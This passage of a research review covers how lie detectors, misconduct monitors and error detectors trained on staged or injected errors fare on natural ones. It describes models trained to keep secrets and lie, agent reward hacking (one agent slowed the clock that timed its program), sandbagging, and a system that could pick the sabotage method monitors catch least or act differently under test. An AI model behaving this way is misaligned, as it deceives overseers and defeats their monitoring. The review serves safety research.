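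The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common inside this model, but the spontaneous lies were better training data. Probes trained on instructed lies also failed to identify the type of spontaneous deception, correctly classifying only 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions. The scenarios were artificial, and a language model judged which answers were deceptive.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers a wider range of lies. In one setting, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the benchmark to train probes on instructed lies and test them on other types. Cooney and colleagues report that both the linear probe and the detector based on unrelated questions performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

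However, some of the labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answers in one setting, its results conflicted with 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to keep secrets and checked that the secrets appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model treated its user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but when asked, it answered that it did not know the user's gender. The table compares lies produced by this training with lies told on instruction or under pressure from a prompt. The ranking score is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

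| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained-in lies | Ranking score: prompted lies | Ranking score: trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The linear probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75 percent of the time, but its alarm threshold had become almost useless. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected for models that revealed their secrets in their reasoning.

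The linear probe again performed at chance when the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt. Its failure therefore wasn't simply due to the lies being trained in, and it probably couldn't recognize this type of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training more likely caused its later drop.

More varied training data may solve much of this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 mostly artificial conversations. In many of them, the model answers a question and then has to say whether its answer was accurate. Each of the two responses can be honest or dishonest, which gives four combinations. A probe therefore can't label the second response correctly just by detecting that the first was a lie.

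They tested one of these probes on two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them was lying. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. This is much better than the results of Cooney and colleagues on similar secrets, and good evidence that a probe trained on staged lies can detect other lies. But the probe was also more complex, combining information from many layers and words, which may explain part of the difference.

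Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task. The best probe had a ranking score of 0.987 on one set of scenarios, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But the researchers had told the agents to pursue the second task, so this test doesn't show how well the probes would detect misconduct an agent chose on its own.

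### Natural misconduct in MALT

MALT, a dataset from the AI evaluation organization METR (2025), contains 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, including both prompted and natural misconduct. It has 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking or ignoring the rules of the task. In one case, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster slowed the clock used to time it.

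The 1,505 prompted runs mostly show sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or related behavior such as sabotage. The agents often mentioned their instructions in their reasoning, which would have made these runs easy to identify. METR therefore had a language model change phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR also put the reasoning from unprompted runs through the same process, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal the label.

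METR tested language models that it had prompted, but not trained, to act as monitors. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging. The difference doesn't show that natural misconduct is easier to detect, because reward hacking usually shows up in an agent's code, while sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking.

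A fair comparison would need both staged and natural examples of the same behavior, which METR couldn't get. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and prompting models to hack rewards didn't work well. The natural cases may also be unusually easy to spot, because METR found them through odd scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack". Even so, one monitor gave a suspicion score of zero to the agent that slowed the clock, although a comment in the code described the trick.

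### Rare and deliberate failures

Serious misconduct is so rare that developers have few natural cases for training a monitor or measuring its recall. Its rarity also means they have to keep the false-alarm rate very low. METR estimates that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent during an evaluation, but that rate would be far too high for a company monitoring millions of runs.

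A capable system may also not fail at random. Suppose there are five ways to sabotage a task, and a monitor catches 95 percent of attempts with each of four methods and 20 percent with the fifth. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 80 percent. If a system worked out which method was hardest to detect and always used it, recall would fall to 20 percent. This could happen even if nobody had trained the system against the monitor.

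The system might also behave differently during tests. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes a test of lie detectors could tell obvious lies during the test and save subtler ones for real use. Some misconduct may also leave no evidence in any single run. METR notes that skilled sandbagging could look just like a weaker model's work, so finding it may require comparing a system's results across many tasks.

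## Making injected errors closer to natural ones

A detector trained on injected errors usually does worse on natural ones, so an obvious remedy is to make the injected errors more realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained language models to catch errors in their own reasoning, using tasks so simple that a few rules could reproduce almost every mistake the models made.

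### Copying a model's own mistakes

One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. The other was to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, at each step filling in a cell that had only one possible number. Wu and colleagues first trained models on correct solutions and studied the mistakes these models still made. For multiplication, they turned the mistakes into six rules for injecting errors, such as adding a carry that shouldn't be there or changing one digit of a result. For Sudoku, they injected illegal moves and moves that filled a cell where more than one number was still possible.

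They put one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions. To inject an error, they replaced a correct step with three new ones:

1. The wrong step. For example, 9,872 + 86,380 becomes 106,252 instead of 96,252.
2. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The correct step.

The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step itself.

To check that the multiplication errors were realistic, the researchers took 100 solutions with a natural error and ran their rules 10,000 times at the place where each error occurred. The rules reproduced the exact error at least once in 95 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

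They then had each model continue a solution that broke off right after an error, and checked whether the model reported a mistake. The table shows how often each model did, in percent.

| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

Qwen2.5 was the exception on multiplication, where it still detected most natural errors, but it corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of the injected ones. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. Training on injected errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the three models and did not raise it for the third.

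The Gemma result is the best evidence that matching the errors isn't enough, because the rules covered 99 percent of Gemma's natural errors. The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, so the collapse on Sudoku may partly reflect a poor match. Coverage is also a weak test, since an error counts as covered even if the rules produce it once in 10,000 tries. By a stricter measure, the rules fit Qwen2.5 best. They had a more than 15 percent chance of producing its exact error in 70 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent of cases for Gemma. A closer match may therefore have helped Qwen2.5, although it was already very good at multiplication.

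The likely reason for the failure is that a model makes mistakes on steps where it would also judge the wrong result to be correct. Suppose a model gets 95 of every 100 steps right and checks a step by redoing it. An error injected at a random step will usually land on one the model can do, so the new result will differ from the injected one and reveal the error. A natural error always lands on a step the model gets wrong, and if the model repeats the mistake, the two results will match and the error will pass the check. A model that always repeated its mistakes would catch at least 95 percent of the injected errors and none of the natural ones, even if both sets contained the same wrong numbers.

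This would also explain the repeated wrong steps, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original step is still the model's most likely output. But placement may not be the whole explanation. The researchers report that more complex ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help, and neither did making the models' output more random.

The experiment used supervised training on toy problems, with models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The natural errors came from a sister model trained on correct solutions, not from the model under test. A larger model might check a step differently from how it computed it, and a detector built from a different model might not share the same weaknesses. Even so, the experiment shows that a nearly complete list of realistic errors can still fail to prepare a model for its own mistakes.

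### Training on errors as they arise

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer without specifying what it should write after an error. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* with solutions that began with an injected error. GPT-4o-mini wrote a flawed first step for each competition problem, and Qwen3-4B had to finish the solution.

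One flawed step gave each angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. The wrong formula gives 360 degrees for each angle of a square. A model can find the error by testing the formula on a square, without anyone pointing it out.

After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 24 percent of problems that began with a flawed step. It solved 19 percent after the same training without flawed steps, and 20 percent before any training. Both trained versions solved 41 percent of ordinary problems, so training with flawed steps did no visible harm. Training on reasoning errors seemed to help slightly more than training on calculation errors (23 percent against 21).

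These differences are too small to rely on. Each score comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the errors in the test, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at recovering from its own errors.

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained models on their own errors instead. They first trained a self-critic in rounds, each time using solutions from the previous round, and had the critic from each round judge the solutions from every round. The table gives the accuracy of the critiques for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

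| Critic | Round 1 solutions | Round 2 solutions | Round 3 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Round 2 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Round 3 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The later critics judged solutions from the previous round more accurately than those from their own round. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which always lags one round behind the model. That is probably only part of the reason. The round 1 critic also did worst on the round 3 solutions, so the remaining errors in those solutions must have been harder for any critic to judge.

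The SCOP method removes the lag by having the current model write a solution, then several critiques of it, then several corrections for each critique. A critique's reward is the share of its corrections that reach the right answer, with a penalty if simple rules detect an invented problem. Solutions and corrections get separate rewards for right answers.

Accuracy rose and then leveled off when the model worked from fresh solutions at every step, whereas it rose and then fell with a fixed set of solutions. But the model with the fixed set also got no practice in solving the problems itself, so the freshness of the solutions was not the only difference between the two setups. SCOP's average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 5.4 points above the best rival method's for one model and 3.7 points above for another.

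The scores measure answers after correction, so they don't show directly how well the model finds errors. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's self-critique turned 11.7 percent of answers from wrong to right but 6.4 percent from right to wrong. The method also needs problems with known answers.

The lag also affects how developers should test a detector. Gupta and Joshi found that a verifier's errors shift as the model it is training improves, and recommend testing the verifier on that model's own outputs.

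### Bugs made by accident

In software, a developer can get natural errors by giving an agent a real task and waiting for it to make a mistake. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 think up and add new features to 128 Python projects. They told it to change at least two files without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they also told the agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose.

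They first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from two existing collections, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. In a second round, they trained it on repairs of just one kind of bug. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and averaged each score over three runs.

| Bugs in the second round | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No second round | 49.9% |
| Inserted on purpose by the agent | 49.9% |
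| SWE-smith (made by rules and language models) | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym (human changes, reversed) | 50.7% |
| Made by accident | 51.9% |

Training on accidental bugs gave the best result and training on intentional ones gave no gain, but the difference is only about ten issues. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse after supervised training on accidental bugs, falling from 41.1 to 40.4 percent, although reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2. There may also have been fewer training examples of accidental bugs, since the paper reports about 1,200 of them but gives the number of intentional ones as 1,200 in one place and 2,300 in another.

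Sonwane and colleagues argue that the accidental bugs worked better because they are more natural. When a language model sorted the bugs into ten types, the accidental bugs had a similar mix of types to real ones. Most intentional bugs involved data the program failed to keep up to date or shared objects it changed by mistake. But the prompt for intentional bugs had suggested such errors, so the narrow mix may come from the prompt rather than from introducing bugs on purpose.

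In other respects, the accidental bugs were the least natural. The average change that introduced one was 4,376 tokens, compared with 394 for the real issues and 435 for the intentional bugs. It touched 4.2 files instead of 1.2, and about half the added lines were documentation. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41 percent of the accidental bugs, 55 percent of the intentional ones and 71 percent of the real ones. The training benefit could therefore come from the bugs being harder to fix rather than more natural.

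Some of the accidental bugs are correct changes that failed tests whose expected results were out of date. In one project, a test compared the available modules with a fixed list, and it failed because the agent had added a module. In another, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a color contrast. A repair agent that trains on such examples may only learn to undo a harmless change, but a detector would learn to flag correct code.

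The experiment also measured repair rather than detection, since the agent received a report of the bug and never had to decide whether one existed. A detector trained to tell the original projects from the broken ones could just look for a large new feature. Feature additions that pass all the tests would make better examples of correct code than the original projects, although some would contain bugs that the tests miss.

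Accidental bugs will also get rarer as agents improve. Sonwane and colleagues suggest having the model being trained write the features, which would make its bugs on-policy errors.

### Bugs left by failed repairs

In self-play, a model creates its own training problems or competes with a copy of itself. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model alternated between inserting bugs into real projects and repairing them.

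To insert a bug, it removes code or brings back an older version, then weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. A program confirms that the change makes some of the original tests fail. It also restores each altered file in turn and checks that at least one failing test then passes, to filter out changes unrelated to the bug.

If a repair attempt fails, the broken code becomes a new problem, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The original bug was deliberate, but the failed repair is an unintended mistake by the model in training, so the new bug is partly natural and also on-policy. The researchers stop after one such layer because further layers would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

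If a share $s$ of repair attempts succeeds, the reward for inserting the bug is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-1.8s & \text{if } 0<s<1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \\ -1 & \text{if the bug is invalid} \end{cases}$$

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.78, and one that it repairs in four of eight gets 0.10. The reward is meant to produce bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair, but a simpler reward for any valid bug worked nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy number gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard.

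Self-play raised the share of real issues solved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently outperformed training on issue descriptions and tests written by people. When the researchers simply asked the model to insert bugs, it settled on trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and improved least. Removing larger pieces of code worked better, and combining removals with older versions of the code worked best. Older versions may contain bugs that programmers made and later fixed, so they are another source of natural errors.

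The comparisons don't isolate the higher-order bugs, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. As with BugPilot, the tests measured repair.

### Games between an error writer and a detector

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs that a critic missed. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the contractors with a second model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to turn correct steps of mathematical solutions into wrong ones, and another to judge whether a step is correct. The error writer wins if the critic misses a real error and loses if the critic finds it.

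Before the game, Chen and colleagues trained the error writer on natural errors. They used human-labeled data from Lightman and colleagues to pair correct and incorrect steps that followed the same partial solution. GPT-4 described how to get from the correct step to the incorrect one, and the writer learned to imitate these descriptions.

To confirm that an altered step is wrong, a language model finishes the solution several times from both versions. The pair counts only if at least 75 percent of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. This check can miss errors that a solver easily repairs, and it excludes errors that still lead to the right answer. But it favors errors that the solver builds on without correcting, unlike many of those in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

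The critic's accuracy on natural errors from ProcessBench rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent. A detector trained on human labels scored 69.7 percent, and a reasoning model that had drafted the critic's first training examples scored 75.2 percent. The test had equal numbers of correct and flawed steps, so these scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores that other detectors get on ProcessBench.

Most of the gain came before the error writer had learned anything from the game. The critic scored 76.8 percent after the first round, which used errors from the original writer, and the improved writer added less than one point. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a writer that imitates natural errors than for training the writer through competition.

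Training on one-sided games even lowered the critic's accuracy, to 72.0 percent. In those games, the improved writer beat the improved critic only 13 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues instead matched the improved writer with the original critic, and the writer won about a third of the time.

The results on longer solutions were mixed. On DeltaBench, a set of long chains of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 54.9 to 60.5 percent, but only because the critic accepted many more correct steps. The share of errors it caught fell from 64.0 to 52.8 percent.

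*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a similar game with a process reward model as the detector. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B, and the error writer altered steps of correct solutions without first learning from natural errors. Its reward was 1 for a wrong step that the detector accepted, 0 for a wrong step that the detector caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct. Half of the detector's training steps were correct. The rest came from current and earlier versions of the writer, so that the detector would keep catching older errors.

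The errors became subtler during training. One problem involves rolling a die whose faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. The chance of then rolling a 2 is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. Early in training, the writer miscounted the odd faces. Later it took the simple average of the two chances and got 1/4. But an even roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is

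$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}=\tfrac{2}{9}$$

Juneja and colleagues used the detector to guide four language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report that accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average than with the best rival process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, which contains problems unlike those in training. The scores in their table imply smaller gains of 2.3 points on average, if every benchmark counts equally, and 3.1 points on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench, another unfamiliar benchmark, was 5.2 points. The direction is fairly consistent, but these scores measure how often the guided models answered correctly, not how many errors the detector found.

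### Keeping the error writer realistic

Rewarding an error writer for fooling a detector does not encourage it to write natural errors. The easiest way to fool a detector is to change nothing important. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalizing harmless edits, the share of edits that made the solver fail fell to 12 percent, from 22 percent before adversarial training. Checking that each edit introduces a real error prevents this, but the error can still be unnatural.

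Wei and colleagues describe an extreme way that a bug writer could, in principle, exploit their reward, which is highest when the model repairs a bug about a fifth of the time. The bug writer could make the program fail at random in four runs out of five, then scramble the code so that nobody could find the cause. It would earn nearly the maximum reward, and the repairer would learn nothing. In a less extreme case, the bug writer might keep using one kind of bug and hide it more and more thoroughly.

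One common safeguard penalizes the writer for moving away from its starting behavior. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the original writer makes error $a$, and $V(a)$ is the average reward for that error, the best strategy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{V(b)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1 percent of the original writer's errors use a strange trick, and only the trick fools the detector, so its reward is 1 and every other error's is 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, the trick's share grows to about 7 percent. With $\tau = 0.1$, it grows to more than 99 percent.

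Juneja and colleagues prove that the penalty never reduces any error's probability to zero, but as the example shows, with a weak penalty every other error can become very rare. They also reward variety in the writer's output, and removing this reward lowered the guided models' accuracy by about 4 points. The penalty preserves the writer's initial behavior, so it keeps errors natural only if they already were. This is a reason to begin with human-labeled errors, as Chen and colleagues did.

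Developers can also restrict the edits. Juneja and colleagues accept an altered step only if it is between half and twice the length of the original and close to it in wording and meaning. This rule excludes nonsense, but also the kind of error that comes from a large misunderstanding.

Another safeguard compares the writer's errors with real ones during training. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes how self-play drifts toward unrealistic bugs when a bug only has to make tests fail, and proposes keeping the writer's bugs close to reference collections. A stronger model can also help identify bugs that are hard for the wrong reasons. In one case from *SWE-growth* (2026), a student model repaired each of two bugs in two of four attempts. A stronger teacher repaired the bug from an untrained writer only once in four attempts, but repaired the bug from a trained writer every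 time, so the trained writer's bug was difficult for the student but clearly solvable.

None of these safeguards adds errors that the error writer can't produce. The detector that Juneja and colleagues trained often failed to notice when a solution applied a theorem whose conditions weren't met. One solution used a test for series whose terms alternate between positive and negative, although the first three terms were negative and the next five positive. The researchers suspect that their error writer was too weak to produce such mistakes.

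The table below also includes two remedies that don't rely on a game between models: two-phase training with real bugs and having people tamper with code.

| Remedy | Need for real errors | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules copied from a model's mistakes (Wu and colleagues) | A sample to copy | Recognition of natural errors | Fell from 83% on injected errors to 20% (Gemma, multiplication) |
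| Reinforcement learning from flawed first steps (Amjith and colleagues) | None | Recovery from injected errors | 24% against 19%, within the range of chance |
| Self-critique of fresh solutions (Bao and colleagues) | The model makes them during training | Answers after correction | 3.7 to 5.4 points above the best rival |
| Accidental bugs (Sonwane and colleagues) | None to start, but the agent has to make mistakes | Repair of real bugs | 51.9% against 49.9% for intentional bugs |
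| Self-play with higher-order bugs (Wei and colleagues) | None, though older code may contain some | Repair of real bugs | Gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points |
| Game with a critic (Chen and colleagues) | Human-labeled steps to start | Detection of natural errors | Rose from 70.8% to 77.7% |
| Game with a process reward model (Juneja and colleagues) | None | Answers of guided models | 3.4 points above the best rival, as reported |
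| Two-phase training (He and colleagues) | 469 to 872 per kind of bug | Detection of real bugs | Precision rose from 3% to 65%, but recall fell from 35% to 14% (wrong variables) |
| Human tampering (McAleese and colleagues) | None for the inserted bugs | Critiques of natural bugs | Higher precision and recall than a comparable ChatGPT model |
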